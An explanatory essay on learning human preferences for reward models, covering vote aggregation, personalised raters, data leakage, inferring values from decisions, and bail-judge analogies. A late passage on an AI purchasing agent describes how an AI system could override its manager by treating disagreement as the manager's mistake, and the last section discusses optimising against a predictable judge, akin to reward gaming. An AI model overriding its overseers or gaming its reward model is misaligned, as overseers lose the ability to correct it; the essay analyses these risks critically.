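Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but the model gives red the highest score. It predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

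This happens because a single score per answer can't reproduce all three percentages. Training stops changing the scores once each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average real one. For red, the predicted rates are 58% against blue and 82% against green, which average to 70%, red's real average. Since a higher score raises an answer's predicted win rate against every opponent, the answer with the highest average win rate must have the highest score.

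Including green therefore changes the result, although nobody ranks it first. If raters compared only red and blue, the model would favour blue. If the developers added a near-copy of green that everyone ranked just below it, red's Borda count would rise to 80% while blue's stayed at 60%. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that near-copies are common in this kind of data because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but developers must then decide which answers count as close.

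Red is a defensible choice because everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five people rank blue last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, Borda tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. Critics object that this rewards bland answers.

A more serious limitation is that choices don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, but a few badly need the information. If leaving it out spares each of 80 students one unit of annoyance but deprives each of 20 students of ten units of benefit, the group loses 120 units overall. Yet the comparisons show only that 80% prefer the answer that doesn't mention the grants. The researchers proved that no method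 can always recover the group's average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, and a model that can give each answer any score. Other conditions lead to different rules. Halpern and colleagues explain that if developers train on the majority's choice for each pair, the model ranks answers by how many pairs they win. This is the Copeland rule, under which blue wins. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues showed in 2025 that training also follows the majority when a single rater labels each comparison.

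Real reward models can't score each answer freely either, because they calculate every score from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. The model has to fit all the comparisons at once, so it may get a unanimous one wrong to fit the rest better.

### How much do models of individual raters gain?

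Modelling raters separately has so far helped very little in tests with real people. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced Meta Reward Modeling, which gives each rater their own weights on two shared reward components. Training repeatedly adjusts a common set of starting weights using a few of one rater's choices, tests the result on that rater's other choices, and then changes the starting weights so that the next adjustment works better.

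The researchers used two datasets. PRISM contains conversations from 1,287 people, an average of six each, and the other dataset contains 40 people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained the model on data from half of the people. Only after training did they give it some of the choices made by each person in the other half.

| Data | People | Pooled model | Meta Reward Modeling |
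|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | seen in training | 64.3% | 64.8% |
| PRISM | new | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| Reddit, 100 choices per person in training | seen in training | 67.8% | 68.7% |
| Reddit, 100 choices per person in training | new (50 choices each) | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| Reddit, 150 choices per person in training | seen in training | 68.1% | 69.0% |
| Reddit, 150 choices per person in training | new (50 choices each) | 68.2% | 69.5% |

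Both models in the table start from the same older version of an existing reward model. The paper's headline gains are larger because they come from a newer version. Without further training, the older version scores about 60% on PRISM. Training it on everyone's choices together adds about five points, and modelling individuals adds another half point.

The model predicted the new Reddit raters' choices slightly better than those of raters seen in training, even though it had at most half as many of the new raters' choices to learn from. Part of the gain may therefore come from better shared components rather than from information about the individual rater. Researchers could test this by adapting the model to each rater using someone else's choices and measuring how much of the gain remains, which is similar to shuffling the judges' names.

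Other methods did worse. On PRISM, LoRe and PAL, which also give each person their own weights, scored 63.0% and 61.5%, below the pooled model's overall 64.4%. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026), a small preliminary study, sorted 21 of the Reddit raters into two groups and trained a model for each. The models scored 53.2% and 52.7%, against 52.1% for one pooled model. Cai and colleagues' pooled model got 68% on the same kind of data, so these near-chance scores reflect the training more than the raters.

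Average accuracy can hide users whom a model predicts poorly. For the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users, Meta Reward Modeling was right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Much of that could be chance, because each user has few test choices. If a model had a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly for every user, and each user had ten test pairs, the worst-predicted tenth would still average about 37%.

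### Simulated preferences and stand-in raters

The higher scores in this field are often for predicting preferences that nobody expressed. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers, each for a different user. For each pair, the researchers started with a question, the user's earlier questions and a list of points that a good answer for that user should cover. The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to cover those points and one to avoid them, and the researchers counted the first as the user's choice. Five annotators checked the answers, but the users never chose between them.

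The best score was 76%, from Gemini 3 Flash in one of the three subject areas. The model had no information about the user, so the score measures how often the "personal" choice is also the one a general-purpose model would make. With the list of points, the same model was right 98% to 99% of the time.

A user's history was harder to use. Adding the user's earlier questions to the input made existing reward models less accurate. Training another model to first turn the history into a list of likely wishes restored their accuracy and often raised it above the original level. Of the several reward models trained for the study, the most accurate was a plain Bradley–Terry model, and it did worse in all three subject areas when it received a summary of the user's profile.

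*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used real people's chatbot conversations, but had three paid annotators stand in for the users. The annotators compared a generic answer with one that drew on facts about the user, and judged the personalised answer no better in 55% of cases. Reward models trained on these ratings had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the annotators' average rating, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

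Disagreement among the annotators doesn't fully explain the low score. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.325 with each other, but averaging three ratings cancels out some of the noise. At that level of agreement, a fourth annotator would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the other three, and a perfect prediction of the annotators' shared view would reach about 0.77. The reward models fell short of both, though they were small and the dataset had only about 1,100 ratings. The result also doesn't show how well a model could predict the users' own choices, since the users never saw the answers.

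Language models are poor substitutes for human raters in judging which facts about a user are relevant to a question. In a study by Zhang, Liu and August, five language models agreed with each other more (with an average kappa of 0.60) than the three annotators did (0.43). But the models agreed with the annotators much less (0.30), because they marked two or three times as many facts relevant as the annotators did. Agreement among AI raters is therefore weak evidence that people would agree.

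### Leakage and shortcuts in rater data

Rater data can leak in many of the same ways as court data. The closest parallel to the French siblings is a person who rates the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues documented such repeats in PRISM. If a random split puts one rating in the training set and the other in the test set, a rater-specific model can repeat the rating it was trained on. It isn't known whether this has inflated any published result.

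Splitting the data by person can also leak information from the training set into the test set if people judged the same prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. If nine of them are in the training set, a model can learn which answer was popular and predict it for the tenth. It would have no such votes for a chatbot's new answers. Cai and colleagues describe splitting their data by person and then dividing each person's choices, but they don't mention keeping prompts in the training set out of the test set. This leak may therefore have affected their results, though it could have helped the pooled model as much as the individual ones.

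A profile can leak test answers if its author has seen the choices it will help to predict. For example, if a language model reads all of someone's choices, including some in the test set, and writes "prefers short answers", the profile contains part of the answer. Ma and colleagues avoided this in their training data by writing profiles from people's questions instead of their choices. Their 98% to 99% result shows how much a leaked profile could add, although they presented it as an upper limit.

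Splitting the data randomly, rather than by date, may also hide a drop in accuracy on later choices. Raters gain experience, companies revise their guidelines, and newer chatbots write different answers. The Groningen team's court models lost at least nine percentage points of accuracy when tested on later cases. None of these rater studies reports a similar test, so we don't know how much accuracy drops when a model trained on a rater's earlier choices predicts later ones.

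Shortcuts are better documented. Unlike leaked information, an answer's length is known before anyone rates it, so a model may legitimately use it. But a score based on length looks like evidence that the model knows what a person wants. On Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on style alone, one using features such as length and punctuation and the other using common words like "the" and "of". They picked the "preferred" answer 61% to 65% of the time.

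The researchers took these scores as evidence that style isn't a reliable shortcut. But guessing would score 50%, so style alone accounts for a good part of the gap between that and the best model's 76%. General quality could also identify some of the preferred answers, since annotators rated the rejected ones less helpful on average (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 to 5.0). However, paraphrasing every answer changed the accuracy of six reward models by about two points at most, so those models can't have depended much on exact wording.

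Zhang, Liu and August found a shortcut specific to personalisation. Several openly available language models rated answers higher if they mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". Human annotators showed almost no such preference.

### Choosing what to do with disagreement

Even if a model predicted every rater perfectly, developers would still need a rule for combining those predictions to choose a chatbot's answer when raters disagree, and different rules favour different people.

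Averaging is the simplest method. It needs only one choice per pair, works for anonymous raters and tends to favour widely acceptable answers, like red in the five-person example. But it ignores how strongly people feel, and the result can depend on which other answers are in the data. Taking a majority vote on each pair first removes some careless choices but also discards the minority's preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

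A second approach is to predict the distribution of scores that different raters would give an answer. This distinguishes an answer that everyone scores 3 out of 5 from one that half of them score 1 and the other half 5. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary model trained on the pooled ratings preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. When they instead predicted distributions and scored each answer near the bottom of its range, this fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Using the average of the same distributions raised the rate of harmful preferences to 32%, so the improvement came from caution about divisive answers.

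The best distributional models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained were about as accurate as ordinary ones at predicting choices. They were better at recognising pairs that divided raters, though their AUC of 0.58 to 0.65 was still not very good. Distributional models also learn best from several labels per pair, which many datasets lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets that have them, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2 now includes its individual ratings. But a distribution doesn't show who disagrees with whom, and developers still have to decide how cautious a model should be, since too much caution would let a few hostile raters veto an answer that most people like.

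In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed a more explicit method called jury learning. The developer decides what kinds of people should sit on a jury, a model predicts how each juror would judge the answer, and the system combines the predicted verdicts. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* similarly models individual raters and then applies a voting rule. The advantage is that developers must say openly whose views count. They can give more seats to the people an answer affects most, such as the low-income students in the admissions example.

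The choice of jurors can change the verdict. In the colour example, a jury of three drawn at random would choose blue over red 70% of the time and red over blue 30%. The verdict also depends on how accurately each juror is modeled. If the juror models are barely more accurate than a pooled model, as on PRISM, twelve simulated jurors may just repeat the pooled prediction twelve times. Their errors would then be similar, so adding jurors wouldn't cancel them out.

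Another way to handle disagreement is to vary the answer. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which assign probabilities to the answers so that no other answer, or mixture of answers, would beat the result in a majority vote on average. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A maximal lottery would give each answer a third of the time, while a ranking would have to break the cycle somewhere. But when one answer beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, so the two people who rank blue last would get blue every time.

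Developers could instead protect the group that does worst. The 2024 method MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward for each group of raters and trains the chatbot to raise the lowest of these rewards. In the colour example, a rule that avoids anyone's last choice would pick red. In the admissions example, protecting the low-income students would mean including the grant information. This approach suits cases where a small group has much more at stake than everyone else.

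However, a small group with extreme views could dictate the answer for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Developers also have to decide which groups count and how to compare their rewards. A group may score badly because its members are inconsistent rather than because the chatbot treats them badly. Cai and colleagues use a related idea to improve predictions, giving more weight in training to the raters their model predicts worst. Removing this weighting lowered accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users by less than one point.

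Protecting a minority also requires data that most preference datasets don't contain. If each person judges only one pair and the group splits evenly, we can't tell whether nobody has a strong preference or the two halves have strong but opposite ones. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these cases apart, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

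## Does predicting a judge show what the judge values?

A model can predict every decision a judge makes and still be wrong about what the judge wants. Decisions depend on both the judge's aims and the judge's beliefs about each case, and different combinations of the two can produce identical decisions. A lawyer forecasting the next ruling doesn't need to separate aims from beliefs, but the developer of a system that acts on the judge's behalf does, because the judge would presumably want the system to pursue the same aims without relying on the same mistaken beliefs.

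### Two judges who decide alike

Two hypothetical bail judges each detain a defendant if they think the risk of flight is above some threshold. The accurate judge has a threshold of 20% and estimates every risk correctly. The alarmist judge has a threshold of 40% but estimates every risk at twice its true value.

| True risk | Accurate judge | Alarmist judge's estimate | Alarmist judge | Alarmist judge, told the true risk |
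|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | release | 20% | release | release |
| 15% | release | 30% | release | release |
| 30% | detain | 60% | detain | release |
| 45% | detain | 90% | detain | detain |

Doubling a risk and comparing it with 40% gives the same answer as comparing the true risk with 20%, so the two judges agree on every defendant. A model trained on one judge's record would predict the other perfectly. But the judges have different values. By Chyn and colleagues' formula for the threshold, with no credit for detaining the right person, the accurate judge thinks releasing someone who flees is four times as bad as detaining someone who wouldn't have fled. The alarmist judge thinks it is one and a half times as bad.

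Suppose the court gives both judges correct risk figures, and both believe them. The accurate judge keeps making the same decisions. The alarmist judge starts releasing defendants whose risk is between 20% and 40%. A model trained on the alarmist judge's old decisions would still predict detention for these defendants, even though the judge never wanted to detain people at that level of risk.

Raters' choices can be ambiguous in the same way. If someone keeps choosing the more confident of two chatbot answers, the choices alone don't show whether they like a confident tone or think that confident answers are more likely to be correct.

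*Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* (2018) suggests that if researchers can predict a decision before the judge has heard the case, the judge may have only weak preferences about its facts. But the judge could also care intensely about a single fact known from the start, such as a war in an asylum applicant's home country, and the decision would be just as predictable.

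### When every possible decision is on record

More data would help with the two bail judges, since they behave differently once they have the correct figures. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks whether unlimited data would be enough to work out, even roughly, what a person wants. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of everything the person would do after any sequence of observations, and he considers the problem wide open even then.

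For the alarmist judge, the table would show more releases after the risk figures arrive. The later decisions are a better guide to the judge's values if the figures corrected a mistake, but the earlier ones are better if the judge gave in to an official-looking number against their better judgment. The table doesn't show which of these happened.

Developers normally improve a model by making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person also reproduces the person's mistakes. Christiano argues that to do better than the person, a system needs a model of those mistakes to determine which parts of the person's behaviour to discard. We can't use accuracy to establish which model of the mistakes is right, because competing models can predict the same behaviour. Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving, where people act fairly rationally and a simple model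 of their errors is about right. Designing a city or running a company is much harder to treat this way.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned a similar argument into a theorem. They describe a person with two parts. A reward function R scores every action in every situation, and a planner p turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and all their biases. If π is the person's behaviour, a planner and a reward function fit the evidence when

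p(R) = π

Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because we can pair each one with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour, π.

A planner that ignores its goal explains nothing, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual remedy, preferring simpler explanations, doesn't rule it out. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits can generate the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Several absurd explanations need only that program and a few extra lines. In one, the person wants nothing and behaves as observed. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do in every situation and never makes a mistake.

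We can also take a sensible explanation of a judge's decisions and reverse both the goal and the skill. Suppose a bail judge wants to free harmless defendants and detain dangerous ones, and is fairly good at it. A judge who wanted to free dangerous defendants and detain harmless ones, but was bad enough at it, would make exactly the same decisions. The second explanation is about as simple as the first.

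These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, because in a contrived one the sensible explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are considerably longer than the absurd ones, because they have to specify human biases in detail. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this conjecture, since a preference for simplicity can't choose between a sensible explanation and its reverse if the two are about equally simple.

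### Assumptions, reasons and experiments

People judge what others want and when they've made a mistake all the time, and they often agree, so the problem can't be hopeless in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An AI system would need some of these assumptions too, and it couldn't learn them from behaviour alone.

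Ordinary reward models already include an assumption about how people's values lead to their choices. Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. With two answers, this gives the Bradley–Terry formula, which treats random inconsistency as error and every consistent tendency as a preference. A rater who regularly picks longer answers is therefore modeled as wanting longer answers, and the alarmist judge is modeled as wanting to detain anyone with a risk above 20%.

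Other models estimate preferences together with a specific bias, such as a tendency to give too much weight to the near future. This can work well if researchers know which bias to look for, but if they choose the wrong one, they may become confident in the wrong preferences.

A judge's stated reasons are also evidence of what the judge values. Suppose the alarmist judge wrote that a 30% risk would have been acceptable but that this defendant's risk was 60%. Anyone with good records could check the second figure. But writing reasons is also behaviour, so we must also assume that the judge is sincere and knows what influenced the decision. Judges may write partly to satisfy a higher court, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions.

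It helps to ask about the facts and the decision separately. *Judging facts, judging norms* criticises the common assumption that a model trained to identify facts is suitable for judging what should happen. One of its examples is courts that use predictions of reoffending to decide bail. If the alarmist judge gave a risk estimate with every decision, we could compare the estimates with what defendants later did and easily see that the judge was doubling the risk. The estimates would also show that the judge's real threshold was 40%.

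Researchers can also create situations in which the competing explanations predict different choices, for example by giving the judge correct risk figures. A similar experiment is easy to run with raters. A developer can record a rater's choice, show the rater a fact-check of both answers, and ask again. If the rater abandons the confident answer after learning that it is wrong, the rater probably chose it at first because they thought it was accurate.

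A more ambitious approach is to look inside the process that produces the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice, playing poker against Bob, calls instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but only if we knew what each part of the program represented. This is much harder to establish for a brain.

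### Checking bail decisions against outcomes

Bail decisions come with evidence that most preference data lack. The law gives the judge a fairly narrow aim, and we later learn whether each released defendant returned to court. Researchers can therefore compare a judge's decisions with these outcomes as well as with other decisions.

In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared bail judges in New York City with an algorithm that predicted which defendants would miss court. In their simulations, using the algorithm's predictions could cut missed court dates by up to about a quarter without detaining more people, or cut detentions by about 40% without more missed dates. Mullainathan, a coauthor, says judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

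Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve, which researchers call the selective labels problem. For example, a judge may detain a man with a clean record because he announces in court that he is leaving the country. An algorithm that has only the records would wrongly rate him as safe, because the judge released most men with similar records and they came back to court.

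Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, who see similar defendants because the court assigns cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, 20 of whom miss court, and a strict judge releases 80 of 100, 16 of whom miss court. The researchers can use the algorithm to pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. They know whether those ten missed court because the lenient judge released them. If eight did, detaining all ten would have left 80 people released and only 12 missing court, four fewer than under the strict judge. The comparison assumes that the two judges are about equally good at noticing risks that aren't in the records.

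Outperforming judges at preventing missed court dates proves that the judges made mistakes only if they had no other goal. A judge who detains a defendant who is accused of violence but unlikely to miss court may be worried about the victim.

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan 2024) addresses this by testing judges one at a time and letting each have different aims. The paper's 2022 draft proves that the test requires some restrictions. If a judge may care about any characteristic of a defendant for its own sake, or if researchers assume nothing about what detained defendants would have done if released, then some set of aims can justify almost any record of decisions. Researchers therefore have to say which characteristics may affect the judge's aims (race, for example) and which can matter only as evidence of risk (such as earlier missed court dates). They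 also have to assume a limit on how many detained defendants would have missed court.

This invented example of the test uses defendants of the same race. Among defendants who had missed court before, 50% of those the judge released missed it again. Of every 100 defendants with clean records, the judge released 70, of whom 7 missed court, and detained 30. A more lenient judge with a similar mix of clean-record defendants released 90 of every 100, of whom 9 missed court. The other ten could add at most 10 more, so at most 19 of every 100 clean-record defendants would miss court if released. Seven of those 19 are already accounted for by defendants the first judge released, so at most 12 of the 30 that judge detained, or 40%, would have missed court.

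The judge released people who missed court 50% of the time and detained people who would have missed it at most 40% of the time. A judge with accurate beliefs and a single risk threshold would not do this, because everyone released would be below the threshold and everyone detained above it. Private impressions of the defendants can't explain it either, because using accurate impressions would have made the released group safer and the detained group riskier.

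Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes of this kind. The true share could be higher, since a judge can pass the test and still be wrong about risk. The alarmist judge would pass, because doubling every risk leaves the defendants in the right order. In the test, this judge would look the same as an accurate judge with a threshold of 20%. Outcome data can therefore reveal that a judge ranks defendants in the wrong order, but it can't distinguish a judge who exaggerates every risk by the same factor from one who is stricter.

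The judges who failed the test reacted too little to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. In the 2022 draft, letting an algorithm decide only those extreme cases never made the overall result worse and could improve it by up to 20%, even under the least favourable assumptions about the missing outcomes. Letting it decide every case could make the result up to 25% worse than under the judges, depending on how the calculation weighted detentions against missed court dates. Choosing those weights is a value judgment that the outcome data can't settle.

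### Discrimination

Outcome data can also show whether judges treat similar defendants differently by race. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, compared the release rates of white and Black defendants in New York City who were alike in whether they would miss court or be arrested for a new crime if released.

The comparison requires the average risk in each group, including the people judges detained. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among released defendants would be the group's average risk. No judge does that, but some come close, so the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and extended the trend to 100%. They could then calculate how often each judge releases people who wouldn't commit misconduct:

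release rate for safe defendants = release rate × (1 − misconduct rate among those released) / (1 − average risk)

Suppose a judge releases 80% of a group of defendants, 25% of those released commit misconduct, and 35% of the whole group would commit misconduct if released. The judge then releases 0.80 × 0.75 / 0.65, or about 92%, of the defendants who would not commit misconduct. A similar calculation gives the release rate for those who would, and comparing both rates by race gives the disparity.

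Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. In the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of that gap remained when comparing defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and 87% of judges had a disparity against Black defendants. This gap would disappear only if average risk among Black defendants were about 52%, well above the 44% that Arnold and colleagues estimated. Judges with large disparities in the first half of their cases also tended to have them in the second half. A judge-specific model would therefore learn part of the disparity as a stable feature of the judge.

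This calculation measures what judges do without explaining why. A judge may be prejudiced, may hold false beliefs about Black defendants, or may be using accurate group averages in place of information about the individual. To separate these causes, Arnold and colleagues needed a second model, with further assumptions about judges' preferences and their skill at recognising risk. They found evidence of both racial bias and reliance on group averages, but this result depends on the further assumptions, while the 4.2 points do not. Heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods can also raise Black defendants' measured risk by leading to more arrests for the same behaviour.

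### Faces

Judges can be consistently influenced by things much stranger than race or charge. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a model to predict bail decisions in a North Carolina county from defendants' records and mug shots. They found that the face alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the model's predictive power.

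The range comes from two ways of measuring accuracy. The model's AUC was 0.78 with all the information and 0.625 with only the mug shot. Guessing scores 0.5, so the face accounted for 0.125 of the 0.28 improvement, or 45%. Measured by the share of variation explained, the face accounted for 3 of 11 percentage points, or 27%. The face therefore matters a lot compared with the other recorded facts, but all of them together explain only 11% of the variation in judges' decisions.

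Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants whose faces the model rated most likely to lead to detention and the quarter it rated least likely. They differed by 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes. Age, gender, race, skin colour and the facial features that psychologists had studied explained little of the face's predictive power.

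To find out what the model had picked up, the researchers generated pairs of artificial faces that were as alike as possible except in their predicted chance of detention. Participants learned to identify the riskier-looking face nearly 70% of the time, and their descriptions of the difference repeatedly mentioned grooming and fullness of face. Judges were less likely to detain defendants who looked well groomed and those with wide, full faces. Among real defendants, detention rates differed between the top and bottom quarters by 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7 for fullness of face. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society hadn't known about either pattern.

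Untidiness might be a sign of risk, but among released defendants, the face predicted new arrests only about half as strongly as it would have to if judges were using it purely as a clue to risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges are mistaken, though there is again no data on how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. They also haven't proved that appearance causes detention. In a laboratory experiment with randomly altered faces, people playing the judge detained the less groomed and thinner-faced defendants more often, but they weren't real judges.

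Few judges would defend detaining someone for messy hair, but a model trained to predict their detention decisions will use messy hair as a predictor because it makes the predictions more accurate.

### Models that beat the expert they copy

A model fitted to an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used a personality test to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to the clinician's judgments, without using the patients' real diagnoses. The resulting formulas had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the clinicians.

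One explanation is that a formula has no occasion noise, because it always gives the same result for the same test scores. If the clinician's departures from the formula are pure noise, then

formula's correlation with the truth = clinician's correlation with the truth / correlation between formula and clinician

Suppose a clinician's judgments have a correlation of 0.28 with the correct answers, and a formula has a correlation of 0.8 with those judgments. If the clinician's departures from the formula are all random error, the formula's correlation with the correct answers would be 0.35. If some of the departures reflect real insight, the gain is smaller, because the formula discards the insight as well.

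The psychologist Robyn Dawes later found that, on the same patients, formulas with random weights (0.30) did about as well as Goldberg's, provided that each weight had the right sign. Formulas with equal weights did better (0.34), and a formula fitted to the real diagnoses did best (0.46). Much of the success of Goldberg's formulas may therefore have come from adding up relevant scores consistently, and little from the particular weights each clinician used. So a model that outperforms an expert hasn't necessarily learned what is distinctive about that expert.

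Ludwig and Mullainathan note that the same thing happens with bail, where a model trained to predict judges can make better decisions than the judges do. But removing noise doesn't remove consistent errors. Suppose the alarmist judge's estimates for defendants with a true risk of 30% average 60% and vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, 30² + 10², or 1,000. Removing all the noise lowers it only to 900, and the judge still detains people who should go free by the judge's own standard.

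Smoothing can make a bias worse. If a rater picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model scores the longer answer 0.85 higher. A system that always chooses the higher-scoring answer would then pick the longer one every time, removing the inconsistency that had limited the effect of the rater's bias.

Some of the apparent noise in judges' decisions reflects information that the model lacks. Magistrates in Harris County, for example, knew how violent an assault was, but the dataset didn't record it. A model that smoothed out the variation in their decisions would treat minor and serious assaults alike.

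### Copying, smoothing or correcting an overseer

A manager might oversee an AI purchasing agent by approving or rejecting its orders. If the manager rejects nearly all orders from foreign suppliers, and rejects more orders of every kind on Friday afternoons, the developers have to decide which of these habits the agent should learn.

The Friday rejections could have a reason, such as a budget that runs out at the end of the week, even though they look like noise. The developers can show the manager pairs of similar orders with different decisions and ask whether anything relevant separates them. If the manager says no, smoothing is justified, because the agent then follows the manager's own view of which differences matter. Without that check, the developers might remove a pattern that had a good but unrecorded reason, or average together decisions from before and after the manager changed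 their mind.

It is harder to tell why the manager rejects most foreign suppliers. The manager may want to support local firms, or may believe that foreign deliveries are usually late. More decisions of the same kind won't distinguish these explanations. The developers could ask the manager to estimate the chance of a late delivery for each order, and compare the estimates with delivery records. As with bail, those records exist only for orders that the manager approved, and the few approved foreign suppliers may be unusually reliable. With the manager's permission, the agent could place some small, cheap orders at random to see how often foreign deliveries are late.

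If foreign deliveries turn out to be on time, the developers can show the manager the figures. A manager who then starts approving those orders was probably mistaken about delivery times. One who keeps rejecting them may have another reason or may not trust the figures, and the developers should ask which.

Copying the manager is reasonable when the choice is a matter of taste or legitimately the manager's to make, or when the evidence doesn't distinguish a preference from a mistake. But the agent also copies the manager's mistakes and gets little guidance on orders unlike any the manager has seen.

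Correcting the manager also requires a standard that the manager accepts, such as punctual delivery, and good evidence that the manager's decisions fall short of it. Rambachan's results are a reason to start with the clearest errors, since replacing all of the judges' decisions could have made things worse.

It also matters who makes the correction. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI system trying to satisfy an imperfectly rational person's preferences can score higher by overriding the person's choices. If the agent decides for itself what counts as a mistake, it can treat any disagreement with the manager as the manager's mistake. Giving the manager the missing facts and asking for a new decision avoids this, as long as the agent doesn't choose which facts the manager sees.

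## What happens when people or AI systems optimise against a predictable judge?

Researchers usually test a court model on cases that nobody shaped to suit it. Once lawyers know which features go with winning, they can add those features to their briefs, and the patterns in the old cases may no longer hold. AI training puts far more pressure on a reward model, because it repeatedly adjusts a chatbot to raise the scores the reward model gives it.

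### A judge who likes being quoted

Suppose an appeal judge is partial to briefs that quote the judge's own past opinions. Strong cases win 80% of the time with or without a quotation. In weak cases, a quotation raises the chance of winning from 30% to 40%. Experienced lawyers already know this and also tend to bring stronger cases. A simple model predicts the judge's decisions using only whether the brief contains a quotation.

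| Briefs | Strong cases | Weak cases | Actual wins | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with a quotation | 80 | 20 | 72% | 72% |
| Before, without one | 20 | 80 | 40% | 40% |
| After every lawyer adds one | 100 | 100 | 60% | 72% |

At first the model is perfectly calibrated. Quoting the judge seems to be worth 32 percentage points, but most of that gap exists because the lawyers who do it have better cases. Once every lawyer quotes the judge, the model predicts 72% for every appeal and can't distinguish between them, even though the judge hasn't changed.

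The lawyers do gain something, because the quotations sway the judge somewhat. Of the 80 weak appeals that now include a quotation, about eight more succeed than before, so the judge's decisions get worse along with the model's predictions. If the judge notices the flattery and starts to discount it, the model will become even less accurate, because it was trained on the old data.

### Choosing the judge

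Lawyers can exploit a judge's predictability more directly by choosing who hears the case, and they did this long before machine learning. In 2021, nearly a quarter of new US patent suits went to one federal judge in Waco, Texas. That courthouse had no other district judge, so anyone who filed there knew who would decide. In 2022 the court began assigning Waco's patent cases at random among a dozen judges.

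Random assignment stops parties from choosing a judge, but they can still react once they learn the name. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. announced its panels early, and Stiglitz quotes one of its judges, Harry Edwards, as saying that some parties might settle to avoid certain panels. If the parties with the most to fear from a panel settle, their cases will be missing from its record, and a model trained on that record may predict similar cases poorly.

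Several companies sell analyses of individual judges. In the marketing that Stiglitz quotes, Lex Machina offers to help lawyers "predict outcomes and gain a competitive edge", and Pre/Dicta offers to tailor motions to their chance of success. Before trusting a vendor's accuracy figure, a buyer would need to know the base rate and whether the vendor recorded its predictions before the rulings.

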